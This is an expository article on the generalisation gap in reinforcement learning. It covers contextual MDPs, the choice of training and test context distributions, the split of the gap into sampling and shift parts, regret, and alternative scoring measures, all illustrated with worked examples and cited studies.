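# The generalisation gap between training and test environments in reinforcement learning

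## Background: families of environments and the contextual Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds with a new situation and a numerical reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Agents often learn in one collection of environments and work in another. A robot may practise in a simulator before it handles real objects, and a game-playing agent may train on a few hundred levels and then face thousands of new ones. The generalisation gap is the fall in average score from the training environments to the test environments. Defining this gap precisely requires a mathematical description of a single environment and of a family of environments.

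### A single environment

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, T, r, ρ). For example, a robot arm might have to pick up a cup and put it on a marked spot. Each state in the set S records the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the cup. The set of actions A contains the torques that the motors can apply. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the arm and cup are in state s′ one time step after the arm takes action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) might be 1 for every step on which the cup stands on the spot and 0 otherwise. The distribution of the initial state is ρ. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

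A policy π is a rule for choosing actions; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the horizon H is the number of steps in it. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. It is random because of ρ, T and often the policy, so the agent aims to maximise the expected return. Tasks without a fixed horizon need a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ and keeps the sum finite.

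A real robot arm rarely has access to the full state. A camera shows the outside of the cup but not how much water is in it. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a set of observations O and an observation function φ, which maps the state to the observation the agent receives. Several states can produce the same observation, so a good policy has to use the history of observations and actions. For example, if the cup rises more slowly than expected for the torque applied, it is probably full.

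### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose a designer trains and tests a robot arm with the same cup, on the same table, from the same starting position. The arm could score highly even if it had learned only a fixed sequence of motor commands.

Nearly every game in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used collection of Atari games, was deterministic, so the same start and the same button presses always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this by following the best trajectory it has found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. It outscored DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image, on two of five games. In Asterix it averaged 6,909 points to DQN's 3,501. The experimenters then made the game repeat the previous action instead of the player's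 chosen one with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

Noise of this kind exposes crude memorising, but agents can memorise in subtler ways that still work despite the noise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on grid mazes containing objects with positive or negative rewards. In some runs they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half, then kept the signs fixed for that training maze, so nothing learned about the objects in one maze helped in another. The agents still came close to the maximum reward when the training set was small, which they could only do by memorising which objects had positive rewards in each maze. Random starting positions and repeated actions, two common precautions, did not reliably prevent or reveal this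 memorising, but a separate set of test mazes did reveal it.

An agent may also learn a shortcut that never fails in its training environment. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. Their scores drop when the opponent stands still, even though this makes the game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) built more than 200 such variations of Atari games, most of them simplifications. On 15 games, they compared people and agents who had practised only the original version. People improved on 13 of the variations. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from the screen, lost more than half its performance on 10. More testing on ordinary Pong would not have revealed the problem, because the opponent's paddle there almost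 always stays level with the ball.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues had already called for testing on many environments in their 2011 paper, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They warned of "environment overfitting", in which a designer's choices, such as the representation and learning rate, specialise the learning algorithm to a benchmark. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" that contains the best policy for the benchmark and learns nothing outperforms every algorithm that learns. They proposed defining a distribution over environments and running each trial in a newly sampled one. For example, a simulated helicopter might have to hover in a wind whose unknown velocity varies between trials. They worried less about a learned policy overfitting its data, since a simulator can always generate more. The maze experiments suggest that this was too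 optimistic, at least when the simulator provides a finite set of levels, but sampling new environments addresses both problems.

### The contextual MDP

For the robot arm, a family of environments might include full and empty cups, smooth and rough tables, and different target spots. The context, c, is the seed, label or list of numbers that fixes which member of the family the agent faces. A contextual MDP is such a family together with a distribution over contexts. With small changes of notation, the definition of Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is the tuple

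(C, S, A, O, T, r, φ, ρ, p)

where C is the set of contexts and p the distribution over them. The states, actions and observations are common to the whole family. The other four components now take the context as an input. It can alter the initial state, ρ(s | c), by moving the cup; the transitions, T(s′ | s, a, c), by filling it; the reward, r(s, a, c), by marking a different spot; or the observations, φ(s, c), by shifting the camera. It can also do several of these at once. Existing test suites use this freedom unevenly. In CARL, a library of environments with adjustable contexts, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualize Me*, count 145 adjustable features, of which 99% affect the transitions and only 4% the reward.

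The environment draws a context from p at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends, which distinguishes context from ordinary randomness. For example, table friction that stays the same throughout an episode is context, but a random jolt during the lift is noise in T. The word "seed" can be ambiguous because a program may use one random seed to build a game level and another to produce noise while the level runs. Kirk and colleagues treat only the first as context.

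Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence*, objects to treating the context as fixed within an episode, because a robot's battery runs down as it works and the friction changes when it steps off a path onto grass. The definition can accommodate both cases if the state includes the changing quantity and the context determines only how it changes. The objection applies more strongly to learning methods that give the agent a single, unchanging context signal.

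Two averages follow from the definition. The first is the expected return of a policy in one environment,

J(π, c) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, c) ],

where the sum runs over the H steps of an episode and the expectation covers the initial state, the noise in the transitions and the policy's own random choices, with c held fixed. The second averages this over contexts:

R(π, p) = E[ J(π, c) ], with c drawn from p.

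For a finite set of contexts, R(π, p) is the sum of p(c) J(π, c) over all c. (Capital R is an average return, and lowercase r is the reward for one step.) J(π, c) measures how well the arm does with one particular cup, and R(π, p) measures how well it does on average over cups drawn from p. A policy can have a good average and still do disastrously with a cup that is rare under p. If the test contexts are drawn from another distribution, q, the same policy's average return is R(π, q).

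The evaluation is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the test environments and no data from them beforehand. This rules out methods that fine-tune a policy on the test environments, but the agent may still adapt within an episode. For example, a policy with memory may lift the cup a little, detect that it is heavy and grip harder, if it learned to do so in training.

### Observed and hidden contexts

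A context is observed if the agent receives it along with its other observations, as when a scale under the cup reports the weight. The policy can then take the form π(a | s, c) and behave differently in each environment. A context is hidden if the agent does not receive it.

Biedenkapp illustrates the difference with an example that has one state. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that observes the context can always get a reward of 1. An agent that doesn't observe it averages one half under any policy if the contexts are equally likely, because each action is right in only one context. Benjamins and colleagues sketch a proof that, for policies that use only the current state, two contexts share an optimal policy unless some state the agent can reach in both requires a different action in each.

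Variation alone therefore does no harm. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013) changed the mass and length of the pole in the cart-pole task, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. They noted that the best policy stayed the same, which was to push the cart towards the side to which the pole is falling. Variation matters when it changes the best action, as it would if the grip that holds a full cup crushed an empty one.

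A hidden context turns the whole family into one partially observable problem, even when the agent sees everything else. The complete state is the pair (s, c). The initial pair has probability p(c) ρ(s | c), and each transition leads from (s, c) to some (s′, c), so the context stays fixed. The process on pairs is an ordinary MDP, but an agent that receives only s cannot tell (s, c₁) from (s, c₂), although the same action may lead to different results in the two. The agent has to infer c from what happens and may need to take actions just to gain information about it, a burden that theory shows can be severe.

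The labels "observed" and "hidden" refer to whether the agent sees the context c, which is not always the information it most needs. In a maze, the seed number may be hidden, but the agent can still see the walls, which is what it needs to navigate. Conversely, even if the agent observes c, the problem is not fully observable if its camera misses part of the state s.

### Related formalisms and what they let vary

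Doshi-Velez and Konidaris posted their paper on the hidden-parameter MDP in August 2013, before the contextual MDP was named. The model describes related tasks, such as swinging bats of different weights and lengths. Each task starts by drawing a vector of hidden parameters from a prior distribution, and this vector determines the transitions. The reward function is the same for every task, since the agent always wants to swing the bat. They pointed out that this is an especially manageable POMDP, because the hidden parameters stay fixed during a task and knowing them leaves an ordinary MDP.

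*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, February 2015) introduced the contextual MDP as a tuple (C, S, A, M(c)), where M assigns to each context an MDP with its own transitions, rewards and initial-state distribution. The paper's leading example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device, and which has to infer the type of visitor it is serving. Although the definition lets rewards and initial states vary between contexts, the analysis keeps them fixed and assumes a small number of hidden contexts. It does not assume a distribution over contexts, so an adversary could choose them. Later definitions add this distribution, which is needed to define R(π, p).

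In *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020) let the hidden parameters change the reward as well as the transitions, as when a robot arm's load has both an unknown weight and an unknown destination. They also proposed a separate hidden variable for each source of variation. Three sources with ten values each give 1,000 possible environments, but an agent that can recombine the values has only 30 to learn about. The older term "hidden-parameter MDP" is now used more loosely. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the rewards of such an MDP depend on the parameter, which may change during an episode.

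Block MDPs began with a different problem, that of learning from images when only a few underlying situations matter. In the definition of Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, a small set of unseen latent states generates a possibly infinite set of observations, and each observation can come from only one latent state. That condition distinguishes a block MDP from a general POMDP, because it guarantees that a perfect decoder from observations to latent states exists. An agent that has learned a good decoder can then plan over the few latent states and ignore the multitude of images. (Confusingly, Du and colleagues use "context" for the observation at each step.)

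Their model describes a single environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extends it to a family of environments that share latent states, transitions and rewards but produce observations differently. For example, they might differ in lighting or in the position of a robot's sensors, but have the same physics. In the notation above, only φ depends on c. *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021) combines the two lines of work, using both a hidden context and block-structured observations.

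### Two readings of the definition

Kirk and colleagues apply the contextual MDP to robots that train in simulation and to the treatment of patients. For a robot arm that places a cup on a table, one family contains both the simulated and the real environments, and the context specifies which one the arm is in. The context affects the transitions, observations and initial states, but probably not the reward, since the cup belongs on the same spot in both. Engineers know the friction in their simulator and could give it to the policy as an input. They usually do not know the friction on a real table, so a policy that relies on this input would lack it there.

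In medicine, the patient is the context. Patients differ in their measurements and in how they respond to treatment, so the transitions differ too. Age and medical history reveal part of the context, and the rest is hidden. Zero-shot evaluation means treating a new patient without retraining the policy, although the policy can still change the dose as test results come in. New patients may well come from the same population as those in the training data. Generalisation is harder for the real arm, because its table may not match any simulated context.

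## Choosing the training and test distributions

A generalisation gap depends on the agent, the training distribution p and the test distribution q. The same policy can show a large gap under one choice of p and q and almost none under another. The experimenter chooses both distributions by deciding which factors vary, over what range and with what probabilities, and also decides how many contexts the agent may train on.

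### What varies, how far and how often

Some environment settings affect an agent's performance far more than others, so a test that varies only the less important ones can make the agent look robust. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the standard version of Pendulum, in which a motor has to swing a rod upright and keep it there. They then multiplied one setting at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. The agent did about equally well whatever the limits on the rod's starting angle and speed, but it did badly in many environments with a different gravity or rod length.

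Convenience often influences which factors designers vary. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments and suites and found that 76% vary the initial state and 53% the observations, but only 36% vary the reward and 35% the transitions. Designers find it easier to rearrange or repaint the objects in a simulator than to make its physics adjustable.

The range has to leave the task possible. Under negative gravity, for example, a simulated robot would float away and never reach its goal. Within that limit, experimenters have a lot of freedom. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks while varying mass, friction, damping, motor strength and limb length. Mass ranged from 0.85 to 1.15 times its normal value in the narrowest setting and from 0.5 to 1.8 times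 in the widest.

They drew each value uniformly from its range, a common choice that can favour values above normal. Their widest range for damping, which resists the motion of the joints, runs from 0.3 to 3 times the normal value, so 74% of uniform draws are above normal. Drawing the logarithm uniformly over the same range would reduce that to 48%. Some methods also adjust the probability of drawing each value as the agent improves during training.

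The last choice is the number of training contexts. The experimenter can have a simulator draw a new context for every episode or restrict the agent to a fixed set. The size of this set is separate from the training time, because an agent that trains for longer on the same 20 contexts gets more practice without seeing any new ones.

### Families indexed by a seed

In many families the context is a random seed. A widely used example is Procgen, a suite of 16 video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Each game includes a program that turns a seed into a level. The seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear, and the same seed always produces the same level.

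To test generalisation, Cobbe and colleagues train an agent on a finite set of levels and test it on the full distribution. For the easy setting, they recommend 200 training levels and 25 million steps. For the hard setting, they use 500 levels and normally 200 million steps. They picked 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to generalise. The training distribution p and the test distribution q are both uniform over all seeds, and the 200 or 500 training levels are a random sample from p.

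The experimenter can change the size of that sample but little else, because a seed's number is unrelated to the features of the level it produces. Seeds 7 and 8 may produce completely different levels, and the levels from seeds 1 to 200 have no more in common than those from any other 200 seeds. An experimenter therefore cannot use seeds to train an agent on levels with few obstacles and test it on levels with many. A different set of training seeds is just another random sample, and testing on a subset of seeds gives a noisier estimate of the same average.

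Kirk and colleagues conclude that purely seeded families allow three kinds of test, in which the agent trains on a single level, a small set of levels, or every level except a few held back for testing. They found no purely seeded benchmark with a single training level, probably because the task would be too hard. Holding back a few levels is common, but they consider it a weak test that detects little beyond memorising.

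Procgen's difficulty setting is a partial exception, since the easy and hard modes draw from different distributions of levels, but it gives only crude control. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) show in *C-Procgen* that some easy-mode levels are harder than some hard-mode levels. They rewrote the generating programs to expose more than 200 parameters, such as the number of lanes in the game Leaper, which made each step about 10% slower.

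Exposing the parameters turns a seeded family into a controllable one, in which the context is a list of meaningful values. An experimenter can then find out which factor causes an agent to fail. But every study can also choose its own settings. Tan and colleagues provide no standard protocol and acknowledge that this will make results hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, using seeds for variety and parameters to control the factors under study. In Obstacle Tower, for instance, a program generates the floor plans of a 3D tower while the experimenter controls its visual appearance.

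### Three relations between p and q

In the simplest case, p and q are the same distribution and the agent trains on a finite sample from it. Procgen is one example, and treating new patients from the same population as the training patients is another.

The two distributions can also have the same support (the same set of possible contexts) but weight those contexts differently. For example, a robot arm might train on tables of which 10% are slippery, then be tested in a kitchen where 50% are. Any weakness on slippery tables would then count five times as much towards its average performance.

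Finally, q may include contexts outside the support of p, which the agent would never encounter however long it trained. For example, a robot arm trained only on dry tables may be tested on a wet one.

Hamed and colleagues changed the relation between p and q by widening the training range while keeping the test environments the same. In their "shifted" test set, mass is either 0.70 to 0.85 or 1.15 to 1.30 times normal. The ranges for the other four parameters also exclude values near normal.

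| Training setting | Range of mass in training | Are the shifted test masses in the training range? |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 only | No |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | No, except at the boundary |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | Some |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | Yes |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | Yes |

The moderate setting covers less of the test distribution than the table suggests, because a context is outside the support if even one of its five parameters is out of range. If test values are drawn uniformly, the probability that a value falls within the moderate training range is 1/3 each for mass and motor strength, 3/7 for damping, and 1/2 each for friction and length. If the draws are also independent, all five values fall within range with probability 1/84. The test set contained 15 environments, so probably none of them was fully within the training range.

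Covering the test contexts did not guarantee better results, since the broad and extensive settings did not consistently beat the narrow and moderate ones. On the finger-spin task, agents trained in the narrow setting did well on the shifted test set. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range is harder to learn and leaves agents less practice on each part of it. But they tested only the best training run for each setting, so luck may have affected the comparison.

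### Interpolation, combination and extrapolation

Test contexts can differ from training contexts in several ways, which Kirk and colleagues illustrate with friction and gravity. In their example, the agent trains either with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1, so it never experiences low friction and low gravity together. On a graph, the training contexts form two sides of a square that meet at (1, 1).

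| Friction | Gravity | What the agent met in training | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Both values together | Interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | Both values, but never together | New combination |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both values, but never together | New combination |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | The gravity but not the friction | Extrapolation in one factor |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Neither value | Extrapolation in both factors |

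Interpolation also includes values between those the agent trained on. If it trained at frictions of 0.6 and 0.7, a test at 0.65 is interpolation. New combinations and extrapolation both test the agent outside the support of p.

Kirk and colleagues define a new combination as a context outside the training set but inside its convex hull, which is the smallest region that contains the training set and every straight line between its points. Their own examples, (0.5, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), do not fit this definition, because the hull here is the triangle in which friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. They fit the looser definition used in the table, under which the agent has met each value but not the pair. The two definitions can require very different amounts of generalisation. The context (0.8, 0.8) satisfies both and lies midway between two training contexts, (0.6, 1) and (1, 0.6).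 At (0.5, 0.5), friction and gravity are both at their lowest, and the context does not lie between any two training contexts.

Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by their likely difficulty. Interpolation along a factor with a natural order, such as friction, should be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve a factor without an order, such as a colour scheme, and then extrapolation along an ordered factor. A new value of an unordered factor should be hardest. A friction of 1.1 is at least close to a training value of 1, but experience of two game modes may not help an agent with a third. Extrapolating in more factors at once makes a test harder, while a wider training range or more training contexts make it easier.

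This ranking is based on reasoning, and an experiment by Benjamins and colleagues partly supports it. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, varying the pole's length and the interval between the agent's actions. When the training contexts filled a rectangle, the agents did fairly well inside it and in large areas beyond it. When the training contexts formed an L, as in the friction and gravity example, the agents did not reliably handle new combinations of the two. However, agents that did not observe the context generally did well when the interval was short, probably because they could correct their mistakes sooner. An unfamiliar context may therefore be easier than a familiar one if the task is easier there.

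### Whether one policy can suit the whole family

An agent may do badly on the test environments because no policy could do well in all of them. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that experimenters check in advance that a single policy exists that is optimal in every training and test environment.

A family passes this check if the seed changes only the initial state and the agent sees the full state. A policy that is optimal from every initial state in the original task is also optimal in each seeded version. The argument fails if the seed also determines random events later in the episode, because the best policy for one seed could then anticipate them.

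A family can fail the check if the reward changes in a way the agent can't see. Benjamins and colleagues describe an empty grid in which the goal may be to the agent's right or left. Suppose the grid is a corridor, the goal is invisible and three steps away, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within three steps. The best policy is to walk right in one context and left in the other. If the contexts are equally likely, no policy can average more than one half, as in Biedenkapp's one-state example. An arrow pointing to the goal would let one policy score 1 in both contexts.

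Giving the agent a memory can also help, but less reliably. In a three-step episode, the agent discovers its mistake too late. In a nine-step episode, it can walk three steps right, find nothing and walk six steps left, so it reaches the goal in either context. If each step is penalised, it still does worse than an agent that knows where the goal is.

Changes in physics can also violate the principle. Irpan and Song point out that many simulated robots observe only the positions and velocities of their joints. A single such observation does not reveal gravity or friction, so a policy without memory cannot act optimally in both low and high gravity. The friction and gravity family therefore violates the principle unless the agent observes the context or can infer it from memory.

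A policy may, however, do well in every context without being optimal in any of them. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use a looser check than strict optimality in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. They call a family overlapping if a single policy can do well in every context without observing which context it is in. In a non-overlapping family, every such policy without memory falls clearly short of the best possible return in at least one context. They class families that vary only mass and friction, or only motor strength and gravity, as overlapping. Families in which the motors sometimes run in reverse are non-overlapping, because the same command then has opposite effects in different contexts.

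In their results, memoryless agents trained on a mixture of contexts averaged 0.71 on overlapping families but only 0.41 on non-overlapping ones, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible return. Amago, an agent with memory, averaged 0.73 on both. Amago is also a much larger network with a different learning algorithm, so memory may not account for the whole difference.

A family that fails the check can produce a small gap or a large one. In the corridor, an agent that always walks right averages one half in both training and testing, so it has no gap despite its poor score. The sign-flipping mazes of Zhang and colleagues produced a large gap, because agents memorised the training mazes and no learning method could have scored as well in new ones.

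## Defining the gap and splitting it into parts

Suppose a simulator draws n contexts, c₁ to cₙ, from the training distribution p, and an agent trains on them. The average return of its policy on these contexts is

R̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ J(π, cᵢ).

The generalisation gap is this training score minus the policy's average return under the test distribution q:

gap(π) = R̂(π) − R(π, q).

A positive gap means the policy does worse in the test environments. Both terms must refer to the same fixed policy and the same kind of return. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this definition, but its formulas discount future rewards only in the training average. When rewards are positive, this lowers the training average and makes the gap look smaller.

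Kirk and colleagues define the gap over subsets of contexts. They start with one distribution over the whole family, choose a training subset and a test subset, and rescale the probabilities within each so that they add up to 1. This suits Procgen, where the training levels are a subset of the test levels. It works less well when the frequency of contexts changes, because rescaling preserves their relative probabilities. For example, if 10% of tables are slippery, the rest are dry, and each kind of table is a single context, a subset can have only 0%, 10% or 100% slippery tables, so it can't represent a kitchen where half the tables are slippery. Two separate distributions, one for training and one for testing, cover both cases. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses them for the physical parameters of simulated robots.

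### The sampling part and the shift part

A policy's score can fall because it suits the particular contexts it trained on, or because the test distribution is different. Adding and subtracting R(π, p), the policy's average over all the contexts it could have trained on, separates these causes exactly:

gap(π) = [R̂(π) − R(π, p)] + [R(π, p) − R(π, q)].

The first bracket is the sampling part and the second is the shift part. In Procgen's standard test, p and q are the same, so the shift part is zero. If a simulator draws a new context for every episode, the sampling part shrinks towards zero as training continues, and any gap that remains comes from the shift.

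For example, imagine a game with many levels, some easy and some hard. Under p, 80% of levels are easy and 20% are hard. Under q, 30% are easy and 70% are hard. A trained policy averages 0.9 on easy levels and 0.5 on hard ones, so

R(π, p) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

R(π, q) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

and the shift part is 0.20. If the policy scored 0.90 on the levels it trained on, the sampling part is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 and the whole gap is 0.28.

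The sampling part of 0.08 could have arisen in different ways. The agent may have partly memorised its training levels, scoring 0.96 on the easy ones and 0.66 on the hard ones, which averages 0.90 with the usual 80/20 mix. Or the training levels may all have been easy by chance, in which case the policy would score 0.90 on them without memorising anything. The probability of this is about 1% with 20 training levels and about 33% with five.

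The sampling part tends to be positive because training favours policies that happen to suit the sampled contexts. For a policy chosen in advance, the average score over those contexts is an unbiased estimate of its expected score under p. If training instead finds the policy with the highest possible score on the sample, that policy scores at least as well there as the policy that is best under p, and no better than that policy under p itself. Its sampling part therefore cannot be negative on average, though it can be negative in a single draw that contains unusually many hard levels. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this optimism "simulation optimization bias".

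Similar splits appear under other names. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* borrows the terms "out-of-sample" and "out-of-distribution" error from supervised learning. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, use "intrinsic" and "external" error. Their samples are episodes rather than contexts. Because they take absolute values, the two errors add up to an upper bound on the gap, not the gap itself. They also class the loss from training on only a few levels as mostly external error, whereas under the definition above it belongs to the sampling part.

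The formulas use exact averages, but an experimenter can only estimate these from a limited number of episodes and test contexts, which adds noise. Some ways of splitting the gap include a separate term for this noise. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) does this for a finite set of test images, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates the error due to sampling prompts from the error due to sampling a language model's answers to them.

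### Harder tests and extra regret

A shift part of 0.20 does not necessarily mean that the policy plays worse in the test environments, because the tests may simply offer less reward. Let J*(c) be the best achievable return in context c, and R*(p) and R*(q) its averages under p and q. The policy's regret is the difference between the best achievable return and its own return. The shift part then splits exactly into

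[R*(p) − R*(q)] + [regret under q − regret under p].

In the example, the best achievable return is 1.0 on easy levels and 0.7 on hard ones.

| | Easy levels | Hard levels | Average under p | Average under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Policy's return | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Even perfect play would score 0.94 − 0.79 = 0.15 lower on q than on p. The other 0.05 is extra regret, which arises because the policy falls further short of perfect play on hard levels and the test distribution contains more of them.

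The change in the best achievable return is the same for every policy, so if two policies have different shift parts on the same p and q, the whole difference comes from extra regret. However, a policy with little extra regret may still have a lot of regret. For example, a policy that falls 0.4 short of the best achievable return on every level has no extra regret.

The split also depends on what "best achievable" means. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, distinguish the best return a tailored policy can get in each environment from the best average return a single policy can get over all environments. The example uses the tailored standard. In the three-step corridor with an invisible goal, always walking right has a regret of one half compared with tailored policies and zero compared with the best single policy. Ye and colleagues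 prove that in some families every policy, however well trained, has substantial regret by the tailored standard unless it can practise in the test environment. Benjamins and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that the regret of policies that ignore the context grows as the range of contexts widens.

Some researchers use "gap" to mean regret. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) defines the "sim-to-real gap" as the difference between the policy's performance in the real environment and the best possible performance there. This definition does not use the score in simulation, so the gap in the example would be 0.17 rather than 0.28.

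### How the gap can mislead

A small gap does not imply a good policy. Kirk and colleagues point out that a random policy is likely to have a gap of about zero, because it has learned nothing that could fail to transfer to the test environments.

A sizeable gap can also be hard to interpret if the scores are close to chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained agents for 8 million steps on Heist, a Procgen game that pays 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise. When the agents always took their most probable action, they averaged 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on test levels, a gap of 0.71. But random play averaged 3.54 and 3.15, so both of the agents' scores were worse than chance. Random play also had a gap of 0.39, though this was within the noise. Keshari recommends measuring random play on both sets of levels whenever reporting a gap.

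An easier test set can hide a failure to generalise. If all the test levels in the example were easy, the policy would average 0.90 on them, the same as on its training levels. The sampling part would still be 0.08, but the shift part would be −0.08, so the gap would be zero.

This may have happened in an experiment by Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026), in *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*. They trained a language model to imitate optimal play in a task with ten energy levels. At each step, the agent either charges, for a small penalty, or works, for a reward proportional to its energy. Charging raises the energy by one level and working lowers it by one, but each change happens only with a certain probability, which was between 0.5 and 1 in the training tasks. They then tested the model on new tasks from the same range and on tasks where the probability was between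 0.3 and 0.5. The test was not strictly zero-shot, because the model first read two examples of optimal play in each test task. The table gives the share of the optimal reward that the model failed to collect.

| Steps per episode | Probability in the training range | Probability below the training range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 15% | 7% |

The model did better outside its training range than inside it. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar tasks may have been easier because the energy level changed less often. These figures are a form of regret, so they account for any change in the best achievable return, but not for a change in how hard that return is to achieve. Random play lost between 46% and 58% of the optimal reward in the training range. Comparing this with its losses in the lower range would help show how forgiving those tasks were.

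The gap can also be misleading if training and test rewards are on different scales. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to race on unfamiliar tracks with six to eight gates. Part of its reward came from passing gates, so even if it flew equally well on every track, it could earn more per lap with eight gates than with six, and a gap between those tracks would partly reflect the number of gates.

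Comparing gaps from different tasks is just as risky, because tasks can be scored on different scales. In the results of Usaratniwart and colleagues, the best method averaged 927 on test versions of a pendulum task and 4,956 on test versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A gap of 500 points would be more than half of the pendulum score but about a tenth of the HalfCheetah score.

### Other ways to score the policy

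Several other measures avoid some of these problems, but each has a weakness. The values below are for the running example, with worst-case return taken over the two types of level.

| Measure | Value | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test return | 0.62 | Test scores | Mixes the policy's skill with the difficulty of the tests |
| Gap | 0.28 | Training and test scores | Can be small for a policy that is bad everywhere |
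| Normalised return | 0.78 | A low and a high reference score | Depends on the choice of references |
| Regret | 0.17 | The best achievable return | The best return is often unknown |
| Worst-case return | 0.50 | Scores for every type of context | One very hard context can determine the result |

Normalised return places a score between two references:

(return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference).

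The table uses 0 and the best achievable average of 0.79, which gives 0.62 / 0.79 = 0.78. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) prefers a ratio of this kind to regret, because regret depends heavily on reward scale. In practice, researchers often use fixed references for each game, which makes scores from different games easier to compare but does not correct for a difference between the training and test levels. Subtracting the same low reference from both scores leaves the gap unchanged, and dividing by the same range only changes its units.

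Keshari instead compares the policy with random play on each set of levels. When the Heist agents sampled actions from their learned probabilities, they scored 4.42 on the training levels, 0.88 above random play, and 2.88 on the test levels, 0.27 below it. Neither difference from random play was statistically significant.

Regret corrects for tests that offer less reward, but calculating it requires the best achievable return. Green and colleagues considered finding that return infeasible for a large number of racetracks. They instead scored each successful run as 1 divided by its fastest lap time and each failure as 0, then averaged over the tracks. This rewards both speed and reliability, but short tracks count for more. A lap of 2.94 seconds on their Figure8 track earns 0.34, while one of 5.14 seconds on the longer SplitS track earns 0.19. They use the score only to compare agents on the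 same set of tracks.

Another substitute for the best achievable return is the score of an agent that trained on the test contexts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking RL Evaluation*, 2025) trained one copy of a language model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. On the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems, both copies of their 7-billion-parameter model answered about 74% of the test questions correctly. Training on the test questions therefore gave no advantage, but this doesn't show that regret was close to zero, because both copies still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

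The same researchers trained five models, each on MATH problems of a single difficulty. The models had nearly identical average scores over all five difficulties, even though those trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones. Worst-case return would expose such a weakness. It also stays the same when only the proportions of the contexts change. In the running example, it is 0.50 under both p and q. But it doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs, and if a context is impossible to solve, every policy gets the same worst-case score.

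### What the gap adds to test return

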